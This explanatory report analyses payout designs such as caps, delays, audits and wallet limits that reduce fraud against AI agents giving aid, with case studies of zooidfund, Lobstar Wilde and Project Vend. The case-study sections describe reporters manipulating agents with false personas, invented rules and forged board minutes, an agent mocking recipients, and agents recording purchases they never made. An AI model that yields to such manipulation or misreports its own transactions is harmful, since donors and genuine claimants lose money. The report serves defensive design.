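# Payout design that limits gains from fabricated need in AI-run aid

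## Fabricated need and the return to a false claim

AI-run aid is giving in which an AI system decides, alone or with light human review, whom to pay and how much. The payer may be a chatbot with its own wallet, a charity's grant-making agent or a program that approves benefit claims. Some of these agents have had very few rules. Lobstar Wilde, for example, had no limit on its gifts. People who want help write to the payer, describe what has happened to them and usually attach supporting evidence, such as a photo of a flooded kitchen, a hospital bill or a bank statement.

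Fabricated need is hardship that a claimant invents or exaggerates to obtain aid. A false claim is a single request for aid that rests on fabricated need or on an identity that is not the claimant's own. A genuine recipient is a person who has a real need and qualifies for the aid. People lied to obtain aid long before AI. According to *Combatting Fraud in Artificial Currency Based Government Benefits Programs* (2024), millions of ineligible people in India hold ration cards for subsidised food, because eligibility depends on facts that a household can hide, such as owning a motor vehicle. Generative AI has made such lies much easier to produce, and it lets one operator run many claimants at once, such as the bots that have posed as students to collect student aid.

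A payer can try to detect false claims and refuse them. It can also use payout design, which means setting a payout's amount, timing, form and follow-up checks so that a false claim earns little even when nobody detects it.

### Why detection weakens

A language model can write a detailed, consistent hardship story in seconds, and fake photographs are now almost as easy to make. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested whether 136 members of the public and four AI models could tell 200 real pictures from 1,200 AI-made versions. The pictures were of the kind people submit in small disputes, including car damage, spoiled food and receipts. On images from the strongest generator, people caught 48.5% of the fakes and the AI models caught 5.9% on average. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so the exact rates may no longer hold. The AI models never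 called a real picture fake, while people rejected 35.8% of the real pictures and 51.3% of the real receipts. An AI payer that judged pictures as these models did would accept honest claimants' pictures, but also almost every good forgery.

Specialised detection software does better, but it also rejects some real documents. In *Beyond Natural Images*, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested six detectors on photographed documents such as receipts and tickets, setting each to pass 95% of the real ones. The best detector caught about 59% of the AI-made documents, compared with 73% of AI-made versions of ordinary photographs. A stricter setting would catch more fakes but reject more real documents.

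Experienced human reviewers may also miss forged documents. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to make 134 forged files from 47 genuine bank statements, pay stubs and tax forms by changing names, addresses and identifying numbers. Three people with loan-review experience returned 132 judgements, and only 14 of these (10.6%) cited a real sign of forgery. In all 14 cases the sign was a mismatch between identifying numbers, which the research team had knowingly left in. The reviewers caught none of the 31 files without a mismatch. This evidence is weak because the study had only three reviewers and no genuine files for comparison, and it comes from a company that sells detection. It does suggest that checking for mismatched numbers still works, at least until forgers learn to keep the numbers consistent. Software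 can compare account numbers across many files faster than a person can.

Identity documents seem to be harder to fake. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, found that publicly available image models can imitate the look of an identity document but not the features that a forensic examination checks. Such an examination therefore protects a payer from these forgeries, but not from someone using a stolen identity.

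*Attacks by Content* (2025) argues that AI agents could be especially vulnerable to charity fraud. Donations peak immediately after a disaster, before there are reliable reports to check a story against. Automated fact-checking is also poor at two of the most useful tests, finding out who is behind an appeal and tracing where its photographs come from.

### What hiring shows about cheap applications

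Even before AI, few payers could verify every story, so they relied partly on the effort an appeal took. A long, specific and well-documented appeal took more work to invent than to write truthfully, so it was some evidence that the need was real. Economists call this a costly signal, and the best data on what happens when that effort is no longer needed come from human employers.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, an online market where people bid for short jobs. Their sample covers about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024, which includes the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and of the platform's own AI writing tool in April 2023. They used a language model to score how closely each application fitted the job post, on a scale from 0 to 18, and click records to estimate how long the applicant had spent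 on it. Before ChatGPT, applicants who spent more time on an application tended to write a better-fitting one, and they were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. Employers valued tailored applications enough that one standard deviation more tailoring raised the chance of being hired as much as bidding $25.67 less.

For applications sent after March 2024, that figure was $14.85. Applications written with the platform's tool scored 11.88 on average, compared with 5.16 for applications before ChatGPT, and the tool-written applications that took more time tended to score lower. The score no longer predicted how the job would turn out. Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without written signals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

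Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied more than five million cover letters for web programming and internet marketing jobs on the same platform around the launch of the writing tool. The correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. Employers relied more on workers' records on the platform instead, and the correlation between reputation scores and replies rose by 22%. This may favour established workers over newcomers.

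The same mechanism applies to aid, though the effect may differ in size. Lying used to take more work than honestly describing what happened and photographing the bills, because a liar had to invent the account and forge the bills. Software now does both. Aid is in some ways the harder case, because an employer eventually sees whether the work gets done, while a donor who sends $100 to a stranger for a flooded kitchen rarely learns whether the flood happened. Relying on a track record is also less attractive in aid, because many genuine recipients are asking for the first time.

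*Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) models how an employer should respond once applications have lost their value, a problem that aid payers share. The employer sees part of each applicant's quality directly, in credentials and work history, and must infer the rest from a report that the applicant can inflate. Inflating takes effort, but less for some applicants than for others. The employer announces a hiring rule, applicants choose their reports in response, and the employer fills a fixed share of places. A strong report can therefore come from a good applicant or from one who is skilled at inflating. As differences in this skill grow, reports become less useful under any hiring rule, including rules that use lotteries. The best rule comes to rank applicants only on the part of their quality that the employer sees directly, which Qian and Yu call strategic feature collapse.

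The result depends on growing differences in how easily applicants can inflate their reports. If faking only became easier for everyone equally, an employer could raise the required report to match. In aid, such differences are easy to imagine between a practised operator with good software and a flood victim with a phone. Qian and Yu also assume that applicants' skill at inflating reports is unrelated to their hidden quality. If the people in deepest need are the worst at producing polished evidence, as seems likely, a polished claim could count against the claimant.

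In aid, the directly observed part is whatever the payer can confirm without the claimant's help, such as a tax record or a map of the flooded streets. Relying on records alone would miss people whom the records do not cover. The model partly remedies this with a dual-track rule, which admits applicants with strong records directly and lets some of the others seek admission through reports. An aid payer could offer the report route to a tenant without a written lease, for example.

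*Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (Li and Qiu, 2026) is closer to aid, and its examples include public housing and food subsidies. Under a strict cutoff, a person just below the line gains the entire benefit from a small exaggeration. Li and Qiu show that the payer does better to randomise near the line, so that the chance of receiving the benefit rises gradually. A little more exaggeration then raises that chance too little to be worthwhile, and people in that range stop exaggerating. However, some people with slightly weaker claims receive aid ahead of people with slightly stronger ones. Like the hiring model, this model is theoretical and uses no field data, but it illustrates how a payer can change the gain from lying without changing the evidence it uses.

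### The return to a false claim

The average profit from one false claim, or the return R, is

R = p(vB − qF) − c − k

where:

- p is the chance that the payer pays the claim;
- B is the payout;
- v is what a dollar of the benefit is worth to someone without the need (1 for cash, less for goods that the person has to resell);
- q is the chance that a later audit catches the claim;
- F is what the payer then takes back or fines;
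- c is the cost of making the claim, including the story and the evidence;
- k is the cost of an identity to claim under.

The total gain is R times the number of claims.

As an illustration with round numbers, suppose a false claim has a 0.2 chance of a $100 cash payout, there are no audits, and an identity costs $5. If the story and documents cost $30 to produce, the expected return is 0.2 × $100 − $30 − $5 = −$15, so a fraudster who calculates the return won't file the claim. If AI cuts the cost of the story and documents to $1, the expected return rises to $14. On average, 200 of every thousand such claims succeed, which earns the fraudster $14,000 and costs the payer $20,000.

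The payer is the same in both cases, but it needs better detection at the new cost. Fraud lost money at the old cost as long as fewer than 35% of false claims succeeded, and at the new cost that threshold is 6%. Suppose the payer adds a detector that stops 59% of the false claims it would otherwise have paid, the rate of the best detector that Fu and colleagues tested. The chance of payment falls from 0.2 to about 0.08, and the return on a false claim is still about +$2. If the detector stops only 5.9%, the average rate for the AI models on the hardest images in the study by Tan and colleagues, the return is about +$13.

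*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on what determines p when the payer is an AI agent. Fifteen AI agents played 1,049 games in which one agent held $100 and another asked it to donate to a cause. The identity of the holder explained 47% of the variation in how much it gave, and the identity of the asker explained 2%. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%. Holders gave away about a fifth of the money on average, close to the $20 that a false claim brings in on average in the example above. But the holders had instructions to keep as much as they could, and the askers had instructions not to deceive. An agent with orders to help people, facing liars, could well pay more often. Training on persuasive dialogues also raised the share that one small model gave away from 12% to 84%. A fraudster who finds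 a generous agent therefore has good reason to send it the same story many times.

The formula also covers a person who exaggerates a real loss. Here B is only the amount gained beyond what a truthful claim would have paid, and k is zero because the person uses their own identity. But the payer knows where to find them, so a fine is more effective than it would be against someone using an invented name.

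### Six payout defences

A per-identity cap limits what one identified person can receive, in total or per period. It limits B, and a fraudster who wants more than the cap has to pay k again for another identity. Without a cap, a fraudster could make ten claims with one $5 identity.

A fixed delay between approval and payment lowers p if contrary information arrives during the wait. Staged disbursement splits the payout into instalments and sets a condition for each one after the first. A false claimant who cannot meet the conditions collects only the first instalment, and one who tries to meet them faces a higher c.

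In-kind aid, given as goods or services instead of cash, lowers v because a person who does not need a food parcel or a home carer gets little from one. Vendor payment, in which the payer sends the money directly to the landlord, clinic or shop that supplies the recipient, lowers v for the same reason. It also raises the cost of a false claim, because the fraudster may have to invent a vendor or bribe a real one.

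A random audit checks a random share of claims after submission or payment. It raises q, but works only to the extent that claimants actually face F.

A rate limit caps how many payments, or how much money, a payer sends out in a given time. It limits how many claims can succeed, but does not change the return on a single claim until the cap is reached. If a thousand false claims arrive in a day and the payer makes at most 50 payments, no more than 5% can succeed and the return on each claim drops to −$1 or below. Genuine claims that arrive on the same day compete for the same 50 payments.

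The table shows how far each defence would have to go, alone, to bring the +$14 return down to zero.

| Defence | Term it changes | Level at which the return is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Per-identity cap | B, and k for repeat claims | B = $30 |
| Staged disbursement | B, and c | First instalment of $30, if false claimants never get a later one |
| Delay | p | p = 0.06 |
| In-kind aid | v | v = 0.30 |
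| Vendor payment | v, and c or k if the fraudster needs a false vendor | v = 0.30, or $14 of added cost |
| Random audit | q and F | qF = $70 |
| Rate limit | Number of paid claims, and p once the ceiling binds | 6% of false claims paid |

The audit row is the most demanding. If the payer can only take back the $100, it has to catch 70% of the false claims it paid. With a $700 penalty, it has to catch 10%. If the claimant has emptied the account and vanished, F is close to zero, so even frequent auditing barely changes the return.

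### Burden

These rules also apply to honest people. Burden is the harm a defence does to genuine recipients through waiting, paperwork, lost choice, smaller payments or wrongful exclusion, which means refusing or failing to reach a genuine recipient. The $30 cap that wipes out the fraudster's profit also takes $70 from everyone who would have received $100. A two-week delay is a small nuisance to an operator with a thousand open claims, but a tenant may lose their flat because of it. In-kind aid can be less of a burden, since a family that would have bought the food anyway loses little, though a family that needed bus fares loses a lot. A good defence lowers the return to a false claim by much more than it lowers the value of a true one.

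A payer that tracks only leakage, the share of aid lost to false claims, theft or bribes, will miss the harm to genuine recipients who are turned away, and could bring leakage to zero by paying nobody. Suppose that 1,000 people ask for $100 each and that 50 of the claims are false. A detector that catches 59% of fake documents and passes 95% of real ones stops about 30 false claims, which saves about $3,000. It also turns away about 48 genuine recipients, who lose a total of about $4,750. Leakage falls from 5% to about 2%, so the detector is a success on that measure alone.

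Paperwork can do harm even when it excludes nobody. Qian and Yu construct a case in which requiring a report selects exactly the same applicants as requiring nothing, but the effort of meeting the requirement uses up nearly all the benefit of being selected. An employer who looks only at who gets hired has no reason to prefer one rule to the other. Similarly, an aid payer that looked only at who got paid would have no reason to drop forms that excluded nobody but cost people $95 in time and fees to collect $100.

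A false claim can accompany a real need. Cybernews' *GoFundMe cancels 81-year-old’s $745K cancer fundraiser after identity raises suspicions* describes an example from human-run crowdfunding. The organiser of an appeal for a woman with cancer had posed as a neighbour but was reportedly a daughter of the family. She told GoFundMe that the rest of the story was true. GoFundMe removed the appeal and refunded $745,000 to donors. The organiser's false identity made this a false claim, and refusing it upheld the platform's rules. If her account is right, the refusal also took the money from a genuine recipient. By the time Cybernews reported the case, the family had raised almost $74,000 through a new appeal on another site, under the organiser's real name.

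## zooidfund: AI agents that donate to unverified campaigns

zooidfund, a crowdfunding platform that opened in 2026, cannot refund donors as GoFundMe did when it removed the cancer appeal, because the money never passes through the platform. People, community groups and charities post appeals there. Donors' own AI agents read the appeals, choose among them and pay in USDC, a digital token worth one US dollar. The founder, Alex Novikau, has worked in humanitarian aid for more than 20 years, including on cash assistance. He wants to find out whether cheap assessment by AI can lead donors to consider needs outside their existing networks.

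### One donation, step by step

According to ClawHub's *zooidfund*, a guide for donors from a directory of add-ons for AI agents, a donor needs an agent and a wallet that can send USDC. The agent first searches the appeals, which it can filter by country, category (such as housing or medical emergency) and amount still needed. For each appeal, it can see the text, the claimant's wallet address, any updates and the number of supporting documents. It can also read which other agents have donated and why. Anyone can do this, but the donor has to register the agent before its first gift.

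To donate, the agent sends the platform the name of the campaign, an amount and a reason. The platform returns the claimant's wallet address, and separate wallet software sends the money over Base, a public blockchain. The agent then reports the transaction's identifier to the platform, which looks up the transaction and checks that the sender, recipient and amount match and that nobody has reported it before. The agent's name, the amount and the reason then appear on a public feed.

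These checks establish that a payment took place, but they don't establish that the need is real. zooidfund moderates appeals for harmful content but does not check whether they are true, and it presents this neutrality as a permanent feature. Some wallet software screens the recipient's address against sanctions lists before sending anything, but this would stop very few fraudsters.

Donors decide how much freedom the agent has. It can browse without giving, ask for approval before each gift, or donate on a schedule. In the guide's sample instruction for scheduled giving, the agent reviews campaigns every Tuesday and gives $50 if one fits its mission and the evidence supports it.

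### Paying to see the evidence

Claimants can upload medical records, property papers, official letters and photographs. An agent can read these files only if its donations over the past 30 days reach a threshold. It also pays $0.01 per request, even for a campaign whose files it has already opened. The threshold was $10 according to ClawHub's guide in May 2026, and $1 according to a forum comment by the founder in mid-2026. The threshold and fee are meant to protect claimants' privacy by making it expensive to copy their files in bulk. The fee alone is a weak barrier, since requesting the evidence for 10,000 campaigns would cost $100.

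A new agent therefore makes its first donations without seeing any evidence. With a $10 threshold and $5 gifts, it donates twice before it can see the files. Because the total covers only the past 30 days, an agent that gave $5 a month would never qualify, and one that paused for a month would lose access. A $1 threshold mostly solves this, since one small gift gives the agent access to the files for a month.

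Agents that cannot see the files are easier to defraud, because a false claimant needs only a story. They can still see the number and types of documents a campaign has. A blank page would raise that number as much as a hospital letter would, and Glama's *zooidfund*, a later listing of the platform's tools, warns agents not to treat the number as a sign of quality.

Once an agent has access, a penny adds little to a $5 gift, so it can afford to read the files every time. But the files may not prove much. The forgeries that Ren and colleagues made with AI agents suggest that such material is no longer much harder to fabricate in volume than the text of an appeal. The guide's case for the files depends on that difference, which was a reasonable assumption a few years ago.

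### A wallet that limits the donor's loss

zooidfund sets no ceiling on what an agent spends. When donors register an agent they accept responsibility for its spending controls, as Glama's listing makes clear. The main control on offer is a separate wallet that holds only the money meant for donations, which ClawHub's guide recommends for most donors. ClawHub's *zooidfund* (2026), a security review dated 10 May, also contains advice to keep the balance low, to limit each donation and the total, and to have a person review unfamiliar campaigns.

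An agent with $50 in its wallet can lose at most $50. This is more dependable than a limit written in the agent's instructions, because a clever appeal might persuade the agent to ignore its instructions but cannot add money to the wallet. If the donor refills the wallet once a week, the balance also limits how much the agent can spend each week.

The wallet protects the donor but barely affects what a fraudster gains from a false claim. A fraudster who receives one $5 gift gains the same amount whether the agent had $50 or $5,000 left.

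### Forty gifts of $5

A donor who limits each gift to $5 has set a cap per donor, whereas the per-identity cap described earlier applies per recipient and limits what one claimant can collect from all donors combined. If a fraudster posts one campaign with a forged hospital bill and 40 agents give $5 each, no donor loses more than $5, but the fraudster collects $200.

In the earlier example, a fraudulent claim costs $6 in total and has a 0.2 chance of being paid. If only one agent considers the claim and gives at most $5, the expected return is 0.2 × $5 − $6 = −$5, so the fraud is not worth attempting. But the fraudster pays the $6 only once, and each additional agent that reads the appeal adds an expected $1. Six agents cover the cost, and 40 bring the expected return to $34. The true cost is probably lower on zooidfund, where claimants seem to need little more than an email address and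 a wallet.

A cap per recipient would have to count gifts from all donors. If the 40 agents judge independently, at least one is almost certain to pay, so the fraudster would lose money only if the cap were below $6. A cap that low would make the platform useless to a family with a $200 bill. A $200 cap would be more sensible. It would leave some profit in fraud but stop one forged file from earning thousands, though a fraudster could get around it by splitting the claim among several false identities.

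zooidfund already has most of the data for such a cap, because it records how much each campaign has received. Glama's listing includes no cap of this kind, though a donor can tell an agent to skip campaigns that have raised more than a chosen amount. That rule would not bind the other 39 agents. The platform could refuse to issue payment instructions above the cap, but it could not block a transfer from one wallet to another.

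Agents can also see one another's donations, which may help a false claim spread. An agent that reads ten favourable explanations before it opens the evidence could easily give them too much weight. Ethan Cole raised a similar concern about an experiment in public grantmaking, and suggested collecting reviewers' first views privately before they read the discussion. A donor could copy this by having the agent assess the evidence before looking at other donations.

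The donation history is also one-sided, because agents post their reasons only when they give. An agent that spots a forgery and declines to donate leaves no warning in the history for the next agent. The platform also tells agents to leave their fraud-detection reasoning out of the public explanation. This avoids teaching forgers what to fix, but it withholds useful information from honest agents. A fraudster could register an agent and have it donate to the fraudster's own campaign. The money would come back, so a favourable public review would cost little more than the network fee. None of the payment checks in the listing would catch this.

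### Which defences zooidfund has

zooidfund itself enforces none of the six payout defences. It leaves two of them to the donor, and its design rules out or weakens the others.

| Defence | Status | How it works on zooidfund |
|---|---|---|
| Per-identity cap | Missing | Donors can limit their own gifts, but nothing limits a claimant's total |
| Delay or staged disbursement | Left to the donor | An agent can wait before it pays, or give a little and return later |
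| In-kind aid | Missing | Every gift is in USDC, so v is close to 1 |
| Vendor payment | Missing | The platform records only payments to the campaign creator's wallet |
| Random audit | Missing | A donor can recheck a claim after paying but cannot recover the money, so F is about zero |
| Rate limit | Left to the donor | The wallet balance and the donation schedule set the pace |

Donors have the most help with staging their donations. The founder maintains a "credibility gate" for donor agents, which appears to be the tool in ClawHub's *Credibility Action Gate*. The agent compiles separate records on matters such as the evidence, the outside context and the claimant's history, and a script then determines how large an action they support. The agent may make the full donation, a limited one or only a small test donation. If the records are weaker, it waits for new evidence or refuses. If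 a record required by the donor's policy is missing, the agent cannot donate any amount. The tool also treats whether a disaster happened and whether it affected this claimant as separate questions, which helps against someone who attaches a false story to a real flood.

A small test donation limits the first loss but reveals little about the claimant, because a fraudster and a flood victim would both accept $5. Staged disbursement works only if the second payment depends on something a false claimant would struggle to provide. A campaign update is not enough, because claimants write their own updates and zooidfund does not check them.

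The gate's design rules also discourage agents from referring cases to a person by default, while the May security review favours human review of unfamiliar campaigns. The gate's approach seems right for a $5 gift, because a few minutes of a person's time would cost more than the gift. The case for human review is much stronger for $50 every week.

### What small, final gifts mean for genuine recipients

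A genuine recipient gets the money soon after the agent decides to give. They can spend it on whatever they need most, and zooidfund takes no fee from it. Nobody can take the money back over a later suspicion, so on zooidfund the family in the GoFundMe case would have kept whatever the agents had already sent, but a fraudster would also keep the money.

A $5 gift is too small to pay a hospital bill. Someone who needs $200 has to convince 40 agents that give $5 each, and may have only a fraction of the rent when it is due. Gifts are small partly because payments are irreversible, and donors who cannot recover a mistaken gift have good reason to give little. Recipients may also have to convert USDC into local money before they can spend it.

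They also give up some privacy, because they may have to show medical records to software that strangers run in order to be believed. They can delete a file from the platform later, but Glama's listing makes agents responsible for keeping copies of any evidence they relied on, so copies may remain.

Novikau describes a further burden, "machine-legibility privilege", in which organisations may win funding just because AI systems find them easy to identify, document and compare. The same could happen with individuals. An agent can more easily believe a tenant with a scanned lease and emailed rent demands than one who pays cash and has no lease. A forger can produce the lease and the emails, so asking for more documents could exclude the second tenant without stopping the forger. Novikau says one of his aims for zooidfund is to test for this effect.

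### Scale and criticism

zooidfund was still tiny in the middle of 2026. Auxiliar's *fund.zooid/zooidfund* (2026), a directory entry dated 13 May, records that the site then showed $189 in total donations and four active agents. The $200 fraud in the example above would have been larger than everything the platform had recorded by then. In July the founder wrote that the only agents active so far were his own, and that the experiment was too small to support conclusions. He was running two, CauseClaw and Hermesmoltycu5to, each with its own wallet, personality and charitable aims. The site's count of four may have included agents that had stopped donating.

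The campaigns came from other people, and the founder described their quality as mixed. He said his agents had already failed in some interesting ways, and that they discuss these failures on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and on a similar site, The Colony. He was still improving their ability to judge credibility and resist manipulation. Since nobody verifies the campaigns, the feed cannot show how many donations went to false claims.

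At this size, a fraudster would have little to gain. If two agents gave $5 each, a fraudster facing the costs and odds used above would expect $2 in gifts and $6 in costs. The same false claim would become profitable if enough agents joined, even if each still gave at most $5. It is not clear that many will join. Novikau has acknowledged that several groups could plausibly benefit from zooidfund, but that this is not necessarily a clear sign of demand.

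The main published criticism is about the founder's claims for the project, not its exposure to fraud. He had presented it partly as a contribution to AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, because records of agents giving money away might eventually help train better models. Cole replied that this was "badly overselling" a narrow donation platform. He thought people could learn little from a small set of donation logs from one unusual setting about the hard problems in alignment, such as deception or how a system behaves when its constraints fail. He thought it would be more honest to call the project an experiment in AI-mediated giving whose data might interest someone later.

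The founder called this criticism fair and agreed that the current activity was in no way a body of alignment data. He still argued that developers have neglected charitable uses of AI agents compared with commercial ones, and that charitable use should produce data relevant to alignment if commercial use does.

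## Lobstar Wilde: an AI agent with no limit on its gifts

A donor on zooidfund can limit the damage from a bad decision by keeping little money in the agent's wallet. Lobstar Wilde, an AI agent that gave money to strangers on Twitter in February 2026, started with $50,000 and had no limit on its gifts. It tried to send one man about $300 but sent him its entire holding of a cryptocurrency.

As pashpashpash recounts in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, the agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. Its creator gave it the wallet, a Twitter account, access to trading services and an instruction to be itself and have fun. Strangers soon launched a cryptocurrency named after it, LOBSTAR, gave it 5% of the supply and directed the trading fees to its wallet. The agent made a habit of choosing people who begged in its replies, buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR for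 them and publicly mocking them as it sent the tokens.

Then a software error made its running conversation unusable, and the creator had to start a new one. The agent's saved files survived, but it had never written down how many tokens it owned. It read its old transcripts and picked up the habit of giving to beggars, but it did not relearn its token balance.

In the new session, a user wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL (the Solana blockchain's currency), worth about $320, for treatment. The agent bought about $300 of LOBSTAR and checked its balance only after the purchase. It saw 52 million tokens, assumed it had just bought them all, and sent them to the user.

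The creator valued the transfer at roughly $450,000, SolanaFloor at about $441,000, and ForkLog at about $250,000. The recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes for only around $40,000, because there were too few buyers to absorb so many tokens at the quoted price, according to DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens*.

### The $300 gift and the accident

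The creator called the tetanus story "made up", though nobody seems to have checked. Even if it was false, it accounts for only about $300 of the loss. The rest came from a bookkeeping error that a true story would have triggered just as easily.

Better detection would probably not have saved the $300 either. The agent gave to beggars for its own amusement and had little reason to care whether their stories were true. A reply on Twitter takes almost no effort to write, so even a 1% chance of a $300 gift, worth $3 on average, makes a false story worth posting. The agent could be stricter when it wanted something in return. Later that day, it paid people $500 each to do small tasks and disqualified three who had faked their submissions with AI-generated images and search results.

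A limit of $500 per payment would have blocked the accidental transfer at any of the reported values but allowed the $300 gift. A limit of $1,000 a day would also have blocked the transfer and held the agent to three $300 gifts a day. The daily limit matters because an agent can repeat a small mistake. With only the $500 limit, it could still have emptied a $50,000 wallet in a hundred payments. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) points out the same gap in the wallets that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has announced for agents, whose controls restrict single payments but not sequences of them.

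Neither limit would have stopped the gift to the man with the tetanus story. Stopping it would have taken a limit well below $300, which would also have shrunk every gift to someone in real need. A low starting balance might not have prevented the accident, because the tokens the agent gave away had come from strangers.

### Project Vend: pleas and forged papers in a shop

Project Vend is a longer record of people trying to talk an AI agent out of money. It was a shop, not an aid programme, and most of the people who tricked it were testing it or having fun. It therefore can't be used to estimate how often claimants lie, but it does show how an agent can respond when they do.

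In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Staff talked it into numerous discount codes and several free items, including a tungsten cube. It lost the most money on a batch of metal cubes that it priced below cost. After an employee questioned the point of a staff discount when nearly every customer was on the staff, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

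Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before placing an order. It also had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, and a person still had to approve its purchases. During this phase, weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as Claudius's chief executive. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop money too. Anthropic concluded that Seymour had helped little, since it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. Anthropic gave more credit to the compulsory price checks.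 An aid payer that has a second copy of its model review each gift may get similarly little protection.

The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes three weeks in which nearly 70 journalists could bargain with Claudius, the AI agent running a vending machine in their newsroom. After more than 140 messages, one reporter convinced it that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it announced two hours of free goods. A colleague then cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away.

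The Journal then tried the second-phase setup, with Seymour in charge. The same reporter produced a forged company document and forged minutes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended Seymour's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius warned Seymour that the minutes looked fabricated and that this seemed to be attempted fraud. Seymour asked for confirmation from a real board member, but after the two agents discussed it further, Seymour accepted the minutes anyway and everything was free again. Nothing in the payment system made the agents act on Claudius's warning.

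Claudius started with $1,000 and was more than $1,000 in the red by the end of the first version, so its starting balance did not cap its losses. The losses stayed small mainly because the shop was small and could give away only what people had bought for it. The newspaper also returned the PlayStation, whereas a donor can't reverse a cryptocurrency payment.

In the first version, each purchase needed approval from the columnist running the experiment, who had little reason to spoil it. In the second version, Claudius could place orders of up to $80 without approval. That limit would rule out another PlayStation, but twelve $80 orders would still use up $960 of the $1,000. The limit also applied only to buying. Once everything was free, customers could empty the machine without Claudius placing an order. A payer's limit has to cover every way value can leave, including refunds and credits.

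A newer agent did better against a forged letter. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test in which about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune asked Vendo, an agent from Andon Labs, to buy supplies for a conference. One editor used Claude to forge a letter on hotel stationery that named senior Fortune staff and presented a request as officially approved. Vendo refused, but it had also refused to buy firearms and marijuana, so it may have objected to the item rather than recognised the forgery.

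Vendo struggled more with the number of requests. It lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made, then ordered everything the night before the conference. Like Lobstar Wilde, it acted on wrong information about its own transactions. An aid agent facing hundreds of claims a day would need a separate ledger of its payments.

### Limits that the payment system enforces

Early in the Journal's test, Claudius said it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions. A persistent customer can overcome a limit that exists only in a model's instructions or promises. *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, gives further reasons to keep limits outside the model: a model may respond differently to the same input, mistake a message for permission to spend, or pay twice when a request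 fails and the software tries again.

AWS's payment service therefore checks each payment against a budget before signing it, and no message to the agent can raise that budget. No single role can both raise a budget and spend from it. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, similarly limits trading agents. The Paypers' *Coinbase adds Agent Controls for AI trading* reports that the limits run on Coinbase's servers and that only the account holder can change them. Both companies have products to sell, but Claudius's record supports their argument.

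Many agent wallets now offer limits that Lobstar Wilde lacked. Circle, which issues USDC, lets owners cap each payment and the daily, weekly and monthly totals. If the owner sets no limit, the wallet can send only 100 USDC a month. These caps count only USDC and its euro equivalent, so they would not have limited a gift of LOBSTAR.

MetaMask's *Outflow policy* describes a limit that does count other tokens. Before signing a transfer, the wallet estimates its dollar value and adds that to a 24-hour total. A payment that would exceed the limit waits for the owner's approval. The estimate can fail for some transactions, and for those MetaMask advises owners to rely on lists of approved addresses. According to MetaMask's *Trading modes*, an owner who wants fewer interruptions can switch to "Beast Mode", which removes both the 24-hour limit and the lists.

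Agents can also pay by card. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes cards that an owner can restrict to certain kinds of business, with limits per charge or per period. The owner's software can also approve or decline each charge as it arrives. A new card has a default limit of $500 a day, but Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* warns that the running total can lag by up to 30 seconds, so an agent that made many payments in a burst could exceed the limit. With Link, Stripe's consumer wallet, the owner must approve every purchase with a fingerprint, face scan or similar check, and cannot raise the daily limit. Link would suit occasional large grants, but not hundreds of $5 gifts.

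Some providers set the budget per session instead of per day. Coinbase's *Agentic Wallets* offers caps per session and per transaction. AWS's *Create a payment session* gives the example of a $100 budget that expires after an hour; the service then denies further payments. Each new session can have its own budget, so a payer who wants a daily ceiling also has to limit the number of sessions.

Approved-payee lists are harder to use in aid than in shopping. A shop can list its suppliers in advance, but an agent that helps strangers would need its owner's approval for each new recipient. A charity that enrols people before paying them could use such a list more easily. A per-identity cap would still need separate records of what each claimant has received, because the wallets' spending caps do not track this.

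### How false claims crowd out genuine ones

A daily ceiling protects the payer's budget, but it can leave genuine claimants unpaid. Suppose an agent makes 50 $100 payments a day. It receives 100 genuine claims and N false ones, can't tell them apart, and chooses recipients at random. It can't lose more than $5,000 a day, so a $50,000 fund would last at least ten days, which gives the owner some time to notice a problem.

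Each claim has a chance of payment of

p = 50 / (100 + N)

As in the earlier example, a false claim costs $6, so its expected profit is $100p − $6. As long as this is positive, fraudsters have a reason to send more false claims, and each one lowers the odds for everyone.

| False claims (N) | Chance of payment | Expected profit per false claim | Genuine claimants paid | Paid to false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
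| 0 | 50% | – | 50 | $0 |
| 100 | 25% | $19 | 25 | $2,500 |
| 400 | 10% | $4 | 10 | $4,000 |
| 733 | 6% | about $0 | 6 | about $4,400 |

Under the rate limit, the incentive to add false claims disappears only when the chance of payment falls to 6%, at about 733 false claims. Genuine claimants then face the same chance, so on average only six of them are paid each day, compared with 50 if nobody cheated. The fraudsters roughly break even, because they spend about $4,400 on stories and identities to collect about $4,400.

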